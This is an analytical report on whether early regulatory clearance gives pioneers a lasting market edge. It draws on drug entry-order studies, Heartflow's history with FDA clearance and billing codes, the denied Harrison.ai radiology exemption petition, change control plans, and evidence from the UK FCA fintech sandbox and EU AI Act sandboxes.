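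The table repeats the sum for other lags, with each entrant at its group's average share of promotion (53%, 29% and 24%).

| Time since the previous launch | Second entrant | Third entrant | Fourth entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 18% | 11% |
| 6 months | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| 2 years | 34% | 17% | 12% |
| 3.5 years or more | 29% | 16% | 12% |

Delay lowers the second entrant's market share but has little effect on the others'. Promotion explains much of the apparent effect of entry order. At a two-year lag, the third drug's share is 17 percentage points below the second's, and 11 of those points come from its smaller share of promotional spending.

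The sample contains no pioneers, but in a class of two drugs the pioneer's share is whatever the follower doesn't have. If the two companies spend equally on promotion, the formula gives a follower that launches with no delay 46% of the market. This is close to an even split, which fits Cha and Yu's finding that a very short lead gives almost no advantage. A follower that launches two years later peaks at 39%, leaving the pioneer with 61%.

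The equation explains 89% of the variation among the 50 drugs, with a median error of about 3 points. But 50 drugs is a small sample for estimating seven effects, and when Régnier and Ridley added back eight drugs they had left out, the equation explained only 74%. They also excluded drugs that patients mostly receive in hospitals and clinics, which are the main buyers of medical AI, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to medical AI. If they did apply, the 7.2 months that the followers in Stern's study saved in review would amount to about 2 points of market share.

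### Which medical AI insurers pay for

Researchers usually measure how often doctors use medical AI by counting insurance claims, because few companies publish usage figures. In the United States, a claim carries a code for each service. The American Medical Association first gives a new kind of service a temporary Category III code, mainly to collect data on how widely doctors use it. After five years, it reviews the service and may grant a permanent Category I code.

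In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023. More than 500 AI devices had FDA authorisation by then, but they found only 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes, and only four of those had more than 1,000 claims. Tests for coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, had 67,306 claims, at least 66% of the AI claims. Software that detects eye damage from diabetes came second with 15,097.

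The order of clearance alone did not produce this ranking. The FDA cleared Perspectum's liver assessment software in September 2017, seven months before the first diabetic eye test, and billing codes for both took effect in 2021. The liver software had 2,428 claims. The leading procedure, coronary analysis, also had a three-year head start in billing, because its codes had been in use since 2018 and those for the other 15 procedures dated from 2021 or later.

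Newer studies cover slightly later data and find much the same concentration. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of claims that radiologists sent between 2018 and 2023 to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan accounted for 90.7% of the AI services Medicare accepted and $7.8 million of the $8 million it paid. Having a billing code did not guarantee payment, and in 2023 Medicare accepted 17,014 of the 53,586 services radiologists submitted.

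Among people with commercial insurance, the same kind of software made up 75% of AI use, according to *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2026), which used a database of 16 million adults. The study counted 6,939 AI services in 2023, up from 335 in 2018. Only about one patient in 1,900 received any over the six years.

Insurance claims leave out a great deal of AI use. For example, a hospital that pays a yearly fee for software to flag urgent scans doesn't bill the insurer separately for it, so the software never appears in the data. The concentration found in these studies therefore partly reflects which software has its own billing code. The codes also don't identify brands, so the studies can't measure how rivals divide a category. Blood-flow software had only one maker. In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare*, Zink, Boone and colleagues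 (2024) called Heartflow its inventor and sole provider.

### Heartflow after its first clearance

Heartflow's main product helps doctors decide whether a narrowed artery needs treatment. Doctors traditionally find out by threading a wire with a pressure sensor into the artery. The result, fractional flow reserve (FFR), runs from 1.0 for no restriction to 0 for a complete blockage, and 0.80 or below counts as significant. Heartflow calculates FFR from a CT scan, using AI and a simulation of blood flow, so some patients can avoid the wire.

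The FDA granted Heartflow's De Novo request on November 26, 2014, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Medicare did not pay for the test for the next three years. Temporary codes took effect in January 2018, and Medicare received 1,083 claims that year, Zink and colleagues found. By 2022 there were 12,363 claims from 323 hospitals. Even then, only 17% of the hospitals that performed the underlying scan billed for Heartflow's analysis of it. The hospitals that billed were larger and more often profitable than the rest.

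Two American heart associations included the test in their 2021 guidelines for chest pain, giving the CT scan their strongest recommendation and the FFR calculation a moderate one. That November, Medicare set a national rate of $930.34 for the test in a doctor's office. A permanent billing code followed in January 2024, more than nine years after clearance. Insurers now cover the test for about 99% of insured Americans.

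Most of Heartflow's revenue came late. *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company expects $262–264 million in revenue in 2026, up about 50%, which implies roughly $176 million in 2025. In the spring, it had forecast $228–232 million for 2026. *Heartflow reports significant revenue growth as CCTA sees wider adoption* (Cardiovascular Business, 2026) dates the company's growing success to the 2021 guidelines. Heartflow still had a net loss of $11.5 million in the third quarter of 2026 and doesn't expect to generate cash until mid-2028.

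Heartflow's market share depends on how the market is defined. It had no competitor in Zink and colleagues' data, but it sees its main rivals as older stress tests, in which doctors watch how the heart copes with exertion. It estimates that it analysed about 19% of the relevant CT scans in the United States in 2025.

### What clearance gave Heartflow, and what it had to add

The 2014 decision allowed Heartflow to sell its software but didn't stop other companies from applying, and Heartflow earned little from it while insurers weren't paying. In the 254-patient trial behind the decision, the software agreed with the pressure wire in 86% of arteries, compared with 65% for doctors reading the scan alone.

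Insurers and guideline authors also want to know whether a test changes what happens to patients, and the company had to pay for much of that evidence after clearance. It sponsored 50 of the roughly 200 studies of its products. The largest randomised study, PRECISE, followed 2,103 people and found that the Heartflow pathway led to 69% fewer invasive examinations of patients who turned out to need no treatment. Others have since added to the evidence, including the Dutch government, which funded a randomised trial in twelve hospitals (Hodson, 2026, *Trial Shows FFRCT Analysis Reduces Unnecessary Invasive Heart Procedures*). After a year, 22% of the patients whose doctors had Heartflow's analysis had undergone an unnecessary invasive examination, compared with 39% of those whose doctors had only the scan.

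Patents are a separate barrier and, unlike a De Novo grant, can keep a rival out. Heartflow held 330 American patents at the end of 2025, the last of which expires in 2044. Some cover ways of calculating FFR that Heartflow doesn't use, including methods based on machine learning alone, which would be an obvious way for a rival to avoid its simulation.

The company also has one group of salespeople who sign up hospitals and another who persuade nearby doctors to order the test. Its operating expenses in the first quarter of 2026 were $71.7 million against revenue of $52.6 million, partly because it was hiring more salespeople. A new hospital takes about a year to approach full use of the test.

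Heartflow's customers pay per analysis and buy no equipment, so they would lose little on hardware by leaving. Heartflow tries to keep them in other ways. It gives hospitals RoadMap, a tool that speeds up the reading of scans, and credits it with improving customer loyalty. It also lists the patients who might benefit from a paid analysis and lets doctors order one with a click. The scans that customers send in become training data, which amounted to more than 160 million annotated images by the end of 2025. A later entrant would struggle to match that quickly, so being early probably did help here.

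Heartflow's second product gives a rough idea of how much being first matters. It measures plaque, the fatty deposits that narrow arteries. The start-up Cleerly won clearance for its plaque software in October 2019, according to Wu and colleagues, and Heartflow won clearance three years later. That is a long lag compared with those in the drug studies, but Heartflow could sell the analysis to hospitals that already sent it their scans. At the end of 2025 it had 1,465 American customers, 489 of which used the plaque product, according to its annual results (Heartflow, 2026). It expects about 1,300 to use it by the end of 2026. Plaque analysis brought in $11.8 million in the third quarter, or 16% of revenue, up from a very small share the year before.

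Without Cleerly's sales figures, outsiders can't tell which company leads. But Heartflow built a business quickly despite a three-year delay, most likely because it already had customers. Its earlier head start in blood flow analysis helped it win those customers, so an early clearance may help a company more in the next market it enters than in the market it was cleared for.

### Rivals can use the same billing codes

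Heartflow shares its billing codes with competitors more directly than any other part of its position, because a code describes a service without naming a brand. Wu and colleagues therefore had to search insurers' policies and company websites to match products to codes. The permanent code for plaque analysis took effect in January 2026, and Medicare's national payment rate covers AI-enabled plaque analysis in general, so Cleerly can bill under the code as easily as Heartflow can.

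New rivals are entering both markets. In October 2026 the FDA cleared Elucid's FFR-IQ, which does the same job as Heartflow's main product (Hodson, 2026, *FFR-CT Software Gets FDA Clearance*). Elucid came through the 510(k) route with its own study, in which the software caught 92.2% of significant blockages and correctly ruled out 93.1% of the others. Elucid should be able to bill from its first sale under a code that took Heartflow nine years to get in permanent form. A month later the FDA cleared Siemens Healthineers' Syngo.CT Coronary Cockpit, which analyses plaque (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears CCTA-Based AI Software for Facilitating Management of Coronary Artery Disease*). Siemens also makes CT scanners, so it already has customers in many of the hospitals that Heartflow wants to reach.

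Sharing a billing code with Heartflow doesn't guarantee that insurers will pay for Elucid's software. Wu and colleagues noticed that insurers often name particular products in their coverage policies, so Elucid may have to persuade them one by one, with much thinner evidence than Heartflow has. Hospitals may also want studies of Elucid's software in ordinary practice before they switch.

The two clearances are too recent to have affected Heartflow's results. If new hospitals also take a year to reach full use of Elucid's test, any loss of customers probably won't be clear before late 2027. Prices could change sooner. Heartflow's gross margin, by its own adjusted measure, was nearly 84% in the third quarter of 2026, so it has plenty of room to cut prices. On the mid-November earnings call, its managers still expected to charge more for plaque analysis from early 2027. Heartflow gained another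 competitor in plaque analysis that same month.

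## When later products can rely on an earlier clearance

Elucid could take the 510(k) route in 2026 because Heartflow had already been through the longer De Novo route. When the FDA granted Heartflow's De Novo request in 2014, it created a category for software that estimates blood flow from a scan, and any company can now apply under that category. A pioneer's spending protects it if followers have to repeat everything it did. If they can build on its work, they may enter for much less, and the pioneer has in effect paid for part of their entry. American law lets followers build on earlier work for most drugs and devices. It gives the first maker of a drug years of protection before followers can do this, but it gives the first maker of a De Novo device none.

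### Drugs: a wait, then a shortcut

A company with a new drug has to run trials showing that it is safe and effective. Another company that wants to sell the same drug could repeat those trials, but that would be expensive and would give some patients a placebo when doctors already know the drug works. Since 1984, the second company has been able to file a much shorter application instead. It shows that its version, the generic, has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that the body absorbs it in the same way. To test absorption, the company typically gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and tracks the drug in their blood. It then divides the generic's average peak concentration by the original's, and does the same for total exposure over time. The 90% confidence interval for each ratio has to fall between 80% and 125%. The FDA relies on its earlier findings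 about the original to judge whether the drug works and what harm it does.

A simple generic usually costs a few million dollars to develop and test, while a new drug costs hundreds of millions, or more than a billion by some estimates that include failures. The FDA's fees differ by less. In fiscal year 2025, the agency charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug with clinical data and about $322,000 to review a generic.

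Followers can't rely on the pioneer's test data to win approval until a period of data exclusivity ends. The length of that period depends on the kind of drug.

| Product | Protection from approval | What the FDA may not do in that time | Can a rival enter with full trials of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 5 years | Accept a generic application (4 years if the generic maker challenges a patent) | Yes |
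| Biologic | 12 years | Approve a close copy that relies on the original (it can accept the application after 4) | Yes |
| Orphan drug, for a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients | 7 years | Approve the same drug for the same rare disease | Usually not |

A new drug's protection lasts longer than five years in practice, because generic makers must wait that long to apply and then wait for the FDA's review. Biologics are large molecules that companies grow in living cells, so rivals can't make exact copies. The near-copies, called biosimilars, need much more testing than generics, and developing one often costs more than $100 million. Orphan exclusivity goes further than the other two because it normally shuts out even a rival that has paid for its own trials of the same drug.

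Patents run alongside these periods and often outlast them. The 1984 law also lets a company recover up to five years of patent life lost during testing and review. Novo Nordisk asked for the full five years for Alhemo, a haemophilia treatment that had spent nine and a half years in testing and review, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The first generic maker to challenge the patents can get 180 days on the market before the FDA approves the next such generic.

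### Devices: a category open to everyone

A medical device with no predicate starts in the highest risk class by default, which would require premarket approval. A De Novo request asks the FDA to put it in a lower class. Alshahrani notes that until 2012, a company could make this request only after filing a 510(k) and being rejected. If the FDA agrees to the request, it creates a classification and a product code for the new type of device. It also sets "special controls", which are requirements that every later device of that type has to meet, such as particular performance tests.

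The next company can then name the pioneer's device as its predicate. It has to show that its device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, it also has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines the classification, the special controls and the safety and effectiveness information the FDA needs for the comparison. A follower still runs its own tests, as Elucid did, and can't see the pioneer's confidential data. But it knows what evidence the FDA has accepted and doesn't have to argue about risk class.

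Pai and Mordaunt (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, describe the De Novo process as cumbersome, expensive and slow compared with the 510(k). In fiscal year 2025, the standard FDA fee was $162,235 for a De Novo request and $24,335 for a 510(k). De Novo review also takes months longer. The pioneer gets no exclusivity, so a rival can file a 510(k) based on the pioneer's device as soon as the FDA grants the De Novo request. Only high-risk devices that need premarket approval, like those in Stern's study, are outside this system, because each company has to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

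Medical AI is a good example of how rivals use such a category. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request from the start-up Viz.ai for software that looks for a blocked large artery on brain scans and alerts the stroke team. By June 2026, 27 manufacturers had won 85 more clearances under the same product code, according to Alshahrani's count, which includes any later clearances won by Viz.ai. One follower, Aidoc, has 35 entries on the FDA's list, more than any company except the big scanner makers. Most of Aidoc's entries are successive clearances of its triage software for different findings.

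The stroke category is an extreme case, accounting for almost half of the 181 clearances that followed De Novo grants for AI devices. The next largest categories, software for diagnosing breast cancer on MRI scans and software for spotting polyps during a colonoscopy, had 21 and 19. Still, later clearances usually do follow a De Novo grant. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 already had at least one under their code, compared with six of the 21 made since then.

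Followers can name another follower as their predicate instead of the pioneer. Some AI products also reached the market without such a pioneer. Alshahrani cites research by Muehlematter and colleagues, who found that a substantial share of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had chains of predicates that began with devices without AI.

An arrangement like this could discourage pioneers. De Novo and premarket approval together fell from 26% of AI authorisations before 2016 to 3% since 2023. Companies may have been avoiding the expensive route, or more predicates may simply have become available. Alshahrani favours the second explanation for radiology, where the first AI device on the list dates from 1998. The number of novel authorisations rose from 10 in 2020–2022 to 28 between January 2023 and June 2026.

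An open category doesn't guarantee competition either. FDA law allowed other companies to follow Heartflow after 2014, but Keya Medical's DeepVessel FFR, which also estimates blood flow from CT scans, did not win 510(k) clearance until 2022. Heartflow's patents and the difficulty of simulating blood flow well probably held rivals back more than its clearance did.

### How many companies get through

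Of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025, 96.2% came through the 510(k) route, but the number of companies behind them depends on how companies are counted. Lee and Youn's data include 576 manufacturers, while Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found 740 in the same list, 502 of which (67.8%) had a single authorisation. They counted every company name separately, so the subsidiaries of one group appear as several manufacturers. Alshahrani's figures are a better guide because they merge the names into corporate groups. Using data to June 2026, Alshahrani found 559 groups, of which 325 (58.1%) had just one authorisation.

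Start-ups held 64.9% of authorisations. Lee and Youn counted a company as a start-up if it was founded in 2010 or later and was still at an early stage or had not gone public. The exact share is uncertain because they relied on founding years and naming conventions for the many small manufacturers.

Golshani and Joseph offer two explanations for the large number of companies with one authorisation. The industry may be young, with many small firms that will later merge or fail, or the cost of repeated reviews may favour larger firms because small ones can't afford a second review. Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* (2025), from a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, interprets a similar pattern in that year's clearances as a sign that the barrier to entry is low.

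Recent entry explains at least part of why many groups have only one authorisation. Nearly half of Alshahrani's groups first appeared on the list in 2023 or later, including 87 in 2025 alone, so many have had little time to win a second. A better test would be to take the companies first authorised in, say, 2019 and count how many had won another authorisation by 2025, but none of these studies does that.

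The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of market concentration, adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares. Lee and Youn calculated it for medical specialties instead, so their figure of 0.612 for 2023–2025, out of a maximum of 1, does not mean that one company has a near-monopoly. Radiology's 77.5% share alone accounts for 0.60 of it. Alshahrani calculated the index for companies and got 133.5 on a scale that runs to 10,000, where US antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

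That low figure is also flawed, because it pools products that don't compete with one another. A hospital looking for stroke software can't buy a sleep monitor instead. For scanners with built-in AI, by contrast, seven large manufacturers hold 72% of the 399 authorisations.

### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for reading X-rays and CT scans, petitioned the FDA to let companies with an earlier clearance launch further products without a new 510(k) submission. The petition covered four types of radiology software. Three detect or assess signs of disease, which is called computer-aided detection and diagnosis (CAD), and the fourth moves urgent scans to the top of the queue. Together, the four types made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition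 to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

The FDA's Federal Register notice lists the conditions. To launch a new triage product without filing a 510(k), a company would need an earlier clearance for triage software. For a detection or diagnosis product, it would need one for any of the other three types. It would also have to monitor the product after launch, train users and give them more information, and meet the existing special controls. A company with no clearance would still have to file a 510(k).

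Under the exemption, a company that qualified through an earlier clearance could have released a new product as soon as it finished testing. A newcomer with an equally good product would have waited about 142 days, the median review time for AI devices in Innolitics' 2025 data. But dozens of followers would have qualified alongside the pioneers, and a newcomer could have joined them by getting one product cleared. It might well have submitted its easiest product first and then launched harder ones without review.

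Harrison.ai based its case on access. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, published after the FDA's decision, the company cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033. It estimated that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Asia. Its main complaint was that the FDA's evidence requirements did not suit software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once. It also argued that manufacturers quietly remove findings from their products to get them through review, and that the FDA does not count how often this happens.

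Most of the 48 public comments opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) objected that a model trained on mammograms may do badly on lung nodules, and that past success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. It also pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones with a new kind of model, as well as small changes to old ones. Radiology software may miss a tumour without anyone noticing for months, and RSNA considered the systems for catching such errors after launch too weak to replace review.

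The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, and did not call for outright rejection. The college's members worried that hospitals would have to check the software themselves, without payment, and that small practices couldn't. Exempt products would also have no public 510(k) summary, the main source of information about a cleared device for outsiders. Losing these summaries would have affected competition too, because followers learn from them what the FDA accepted. The billing codes in the previous section might also have been harder to get, since the criteria for a permanent code refer to FDA clearance.

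By law, an exemption petition is granted by default if the FDA doesn't respond within 180 days, so the FDA had until April 20, 2026 to answer the one filed on October 22. It denied the petition on April 1. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* gives the fullest account of the letter. The central reason was that a clearance covers one product compared with one predicate. The agency wrote that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind that product, let alone those a future product would need. Detection and diagnosis also call for different tests, and the choice of data for one disease may not carry over to another.

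One of the FDA's criteria for exemptions is whether users would readily notice a change that made the device less safe. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would, because they look at the same images as the software. The agency replied that a doctor often can't tell whether a mark on a screening mammogram is a false alarm until the patient has had a biopsy. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also believed the law did not allow it to grant the exemption.

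According to the letter, over several years the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) it eventually cleared under one CAD product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. During a hold, the FDA stops the review clock and asks the company for more information. Many of the manufacturers already had a CAD authorisation, which weakens the argument that experience makes review unnecessary. Harrison.ai took the holds as evidence that the FDA's expectations were at fault, since even experienced companies couldn't meet them the first time.

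The figure doesn't settle the matter, because holds are common for 510(k) applications of all kinds and all of these devices eventually won clearance. It would help to know how often the company had to change its software during the hold, and how often it only had to supply a better study. If reviewers were mostly catching weak software, the FDA's case is very strong. If they were mostly asking for paperwork, Harrison.ai has a point about cost, but that wouldn't justify sparing only companies with a clearance.

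Newcomers could also benefit from the changes that Harrison.ai has asked for since the refusal. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of multi-reader studies, in which a group of radiologists reads the same scans with and without the AI. It also wants the agency to accept more data from outside the United States. That would help companies with customers abroad, including Harrison.ai, which sells in more than 40 countries.

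In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that the FDA had given its software for drafting radiology reports a breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and prioritized review (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). If the software is the first of its kind to reach the market and needs a De Novo decision, that decision will create a device category that rivals can also use.

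### Updating a cleared product

In its letter, the FDA suggested a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as another way to get some of what Harrison.ai wanted. Normally, a company has to file a new 510(k) for any change to a cleared device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The company initially decides for itself whether a change meets that standard, and can face enforcement action later if it gets this wrong. In *Warning Letters*, Gonzalez and Mullen (2025) call this decision one of the greyest areas in device regulation. The rule is particularly awkward for AI because developers can improve a model by retraining it on new data, possibly several times a year.

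With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company describes its planned changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, the plan must list the modifications, give a protocol for making and testing each one, including the results it must achieve, and assess the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, but any other change falls under the ordinary rule.

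One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring from CT scans. As part of the De Novo grant, the FDA approved a plan for updating the model, which the developers later used. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules they had to follow. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (catching the disease) and specificity (ruling it out), and it could not do worse than the original in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

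A company with a plan can have an advantage over a rival without one. Suppose both have an improved model ready on January 1. The company with a plan can release it once it passes the agreed tests. The other has to file a 510(k), and if the review takes the median 142 days, its customers get the improvement in late May. If both companies retrain every six months, the second will be one version behind for most of the year.

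But a newcomer can get the same advantage by including a plan in its first application, while a company with an older clearance and no plan has to make a new submission to get one. In that respect, PCCPs are much fairer to followers than Harrison.ai's exemption would have been. They are also much narrower, since a plan can't change what a product is used for. Harrison.ai objected that the plans leave in place the evidence requirements it considers wrong for software that checks for many findings at once.

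The FDA's rule on predicates also helps followers. When a device with a plan serves as a predicate, a new applicant compares its product with the version that the FDA originally cleared, so the pioneer's later improvements don't raise the standard for clearance. The follower may still struggle to sell software that is only as good as the pioneer's first version.

Companies already on the market have an advantage in using a plan, because retraining needs new data and their customers may supply it. Writing a good plan also takes regulatory skill, which larger companies are more likely to have. It is hard to tell how much this matters because few devices have plans so far. In 2024, 28 of 168 authorised AI devices (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and Innolitics counted 30 among 295 clearances in 2025 (10%).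 The 2025 count comes from an AI-assisted search that missed the end of the year, so the apparent fall may not be real. Neither count separates large companies from small ones, or first-time applicants from experienced ones.

RSNA would go further and make the plans compulsory. It also wants hospitals to be able to report problems directly to the FDA, because a company that monitors its own updates may miss how its software interacts with other products. A compulsory plan would probably make updates safer and easier to follow, but it would also add a fixed cost to every first application, which would be hardest for start-ups with one product.

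## What regulatory sandboxes do for the firms admitted

A regulatory sandbox gives firms official advice while they test their products, which can help a start-up with the cost of a first application. Rivals outside don't get this help, so admission could be an early advantage even though it isn't clearance. The best evidence comes from financial firms in the United Kingdom, which raised more money soon after they entered the sandbox but were already stronger than similar firms before that.

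### How the British scheme works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, announced the first sandbox in November 2015, and other countries soon copied it. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes how the FCA's sandbox works. Firms apply with a test plan, and the FCA admits those that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test, complete the paperwork for authorisation and work out which rules apply. The firm then receives a restricted authorisation and sells to a limited set of customers for six months, reporting to the FCA throughout. At the end it submits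 a final report and leaves the sandbox. Many firms then apply for permanent authorisation, while others find that they don't need it or that they have to rethink the business.

Between November 2016 and April 2019 the FCA admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five cohorts. Most were small, but large banks such as Lloyds and HSBC took part too. The sandbox now takes applications at any time and has supported almost 200 firms, according to *The Role of Regulatory Sandboxes in FinTech Innovation* (2025).

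### More money after admission

A sandbox firm might attract investors only because the FCA picked a good firm that would have raised the money anyway. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared sandbox firms with one another. All of them had passed the FCA's selection, but they entered at different times, so a firm that entered in June 2017 could be compared with firms that did not enter until 2018 or 2019. The data on deals came from PitchBook, a commercial database, and ran from 2014 to mid-2019. The sample was 56 firms, after leaving out large firms and those with missing data.

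Firms that had entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting, or $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. If that increase lasted two years, their chance of at least one deal in that time would rise from about 40% to 54%. A comparison of 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location gave almost the same results, 15.1% and 3.3 points.

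The increase in the chance of a deal is easier to interpret than the 15% increase in the amount raised. If firms raised money 50% more often and the typical deal stayed the same size, they would raise 50% more in total. The 15% estimate is probably lower because the researchers measured amounts as the logarithm of one plus the money raised. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and with so many zeros the percentage depends partly on whether the researchers count in dollars or in millions of dollars.

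The effect on funding appeared in the first quarter after entry, peaked within a year and was gone after about two. Cornelli and colleagues think investors treated admission as evidence of quality, because funding would have risen gradually if investors had been learning from the firms' performance. The gains were larger for small and young firms, which outsiders know least about. After entry, firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of investors from abroad, who would have the most use for such evidence.

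The case officers' advice seems to have mattered as well. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from entry, presumably because they already knew the rules. Cornelli and colleagues take these differences as evidence against a third explanation, that firms benefit from the sandbox only through publicity, since publicity should help every firm. They concede in a footnote that publicity could help unknown firms most.

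The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that entering the sandbox increased firms' survival rates and patenting. The effect on survival is harder to attribute to the sandbox than the effect on funding. Every firm that enters, whether early or late, must have survived until it entered, so the comparison has to be with firms that never entered, and those may simply be weaker.

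### Stronger before they entered

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and distinguished two things a sandbox might do. It might screen, by admitting firms that are better than similar firms outside. It might also give firms momentum, so that they do better after entry than before. They paired each sandbox firm with a randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, which gave them 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising records. The averages were as follows.

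| | Paired firms outside | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Assets | £4.4 million | £2.2 million | £3.6 million |
| Share of quarters in which the firm raised money | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |

Before they entered the sandbox, the admitted firms already had more employees than the firms outside and raised money about 50% more often. Anyone who compared the two groups only after the test would credit the sandbox with this existing lead.

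Sandbox firms grew after entry, but so do most young firms. Once Hellmann and colleagues allowed for age, industry and year, none of the changes after entry was statistically significant. They repeated the analysis with sandbox firms alone, comparing early entrants with later ones as Cornelli and colleagues had done, and again found no boost after entry.

### Reconciling the two studies

Hellmann and colleagues studied few firms, so their estimates are imprecise. Their best estimate is that a firm's chance of raising money in a quarter fell by about 1 percentage point after entry, but the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of 6. That range includes the 3.1-point rise in the other study. However, a 50% increase on a starting rate of nearly 20% would be about 10 points, which is outside the range, so some disagreement remains.

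The two studies also followed firms for different lengths of time. The data in the first study stop in mid-2019, which gives the first cohort 11 quarters in or after the sandbox and the fifth cohort only one. Hellmann and colleagues followed the average firm for more than ten quarters after entry. A boost to fundraising that lasted a year or two would cover most of the shorter period but be diluted over the longer one. If that explains the different results, the sandbox mostly helped firms raise money sooner, and over three years they raised it about as often as they would have anyway.

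Hellmann and colleagues suggest another reason. The other team's equation lets the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the gender of its chief executive, while theirs doesn't. Unless researchers adjust for this, the main estimate from such an equation gives the effect for one particular type of firm, which may differ noticeably from the average effect.

The FCA's preference for strong firms inflates any comparison between firms inside the sandbox and firms outside it, which is why Hellmann and colleagues count that gap as screening. Comparing the same firm before and after entry removes the effect of any strength it had all along, but not the effect of timing. A firm is likely to apply when its product is nearly ready, and investors may be keenest then too, so entry can coincide with funding that would have come anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no rise in funding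 before entry, which is reassuring, but they would also have found none if the product launch and admission happened at the same time.

Timing can also hide a benefit. A firm that has just raised money to pay for its test won't need more for a while, so its fundraising record will look worse after entry than before. This may partly explain the fall from 19.6% to 16.2% in the table. Comparing admitted firms with those the FCA turned down would help settle the question, but neither study does this.

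### What rivals gain

Hellmann and colleagues found stronger evidence of benefits for firms outside the sandbox. For each industry and quarter from 2015 to 2020, they counted how many high-growth start-ups were founded and how many raised capital, excluding sandbox firms. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups were founded in its industry two and three quarters later, and more of its rivals raised capital four quarters later.

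They think rivals were copying what the regulator had accepted. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK, which let the public buy small stakes in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform then knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method. An FDA De Novo grant helps later applicants in much the same way.

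The finding has weaknesses. The researchers tested two outcomes in each of nine quarters around entry, and one or two of the 18 estimates could look significant by chance. The FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow. However, the reported increases all came after entry, and the gap of six to twelve months is about the time rivals would need to see a test and react.

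### Exclusive operation after the test

Some regulators may want to delay copying by rivals. By most accounts, South Korea does this in finance. Its Special Act on Support for Financial Innovation, in force since April 2019, exempts selected services from some licensing rules for up to two years, which the regulator can extend once. A firm that then gets a full licence can ask for the exclusive right to run the service for up to two more years. The argument, similar to the one for data exclusivity in drugs, is that a firm may hesitate to pay to settle a question with the regulator if every competitor can use the answer.

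The FCA grants no exclusive period, so the British studies can't show what effect one would have. Evidence from drug markets is a rough guide. In Yan's data, followers that arrived within two years of the pioneer did not do significantly worse, so two exclusive years might give a firm little lasting advantage. But in South Korea the exclusive years come after the test, so a firm with no rival testing alongside it could have four years alone. Cha and Yu found a substantial advantage for pioneers whose lead was three years or more. An exclusive period would also delay the new entry that Hellmann and colleagues found in Britain.

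### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every EU country to set up an AI regulatory sandbox or join one. Firms that choose to take part agree on a plan with the authority for developing and testing their system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the results and, if the firm asks, provides written proof of what the firm completed. Officials' advice could be more useful to firms in these sandboxes than in British finance, because the technical standards that set out how to comply are late.

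Under *Art. 57* of the EU AI Act, market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, and notified bodies must take these documents "positively into account" in the conformity assessment that follows, with the aim of speeding it up "to a reasonable extent". The article does not specify how much weight the documents must be given.

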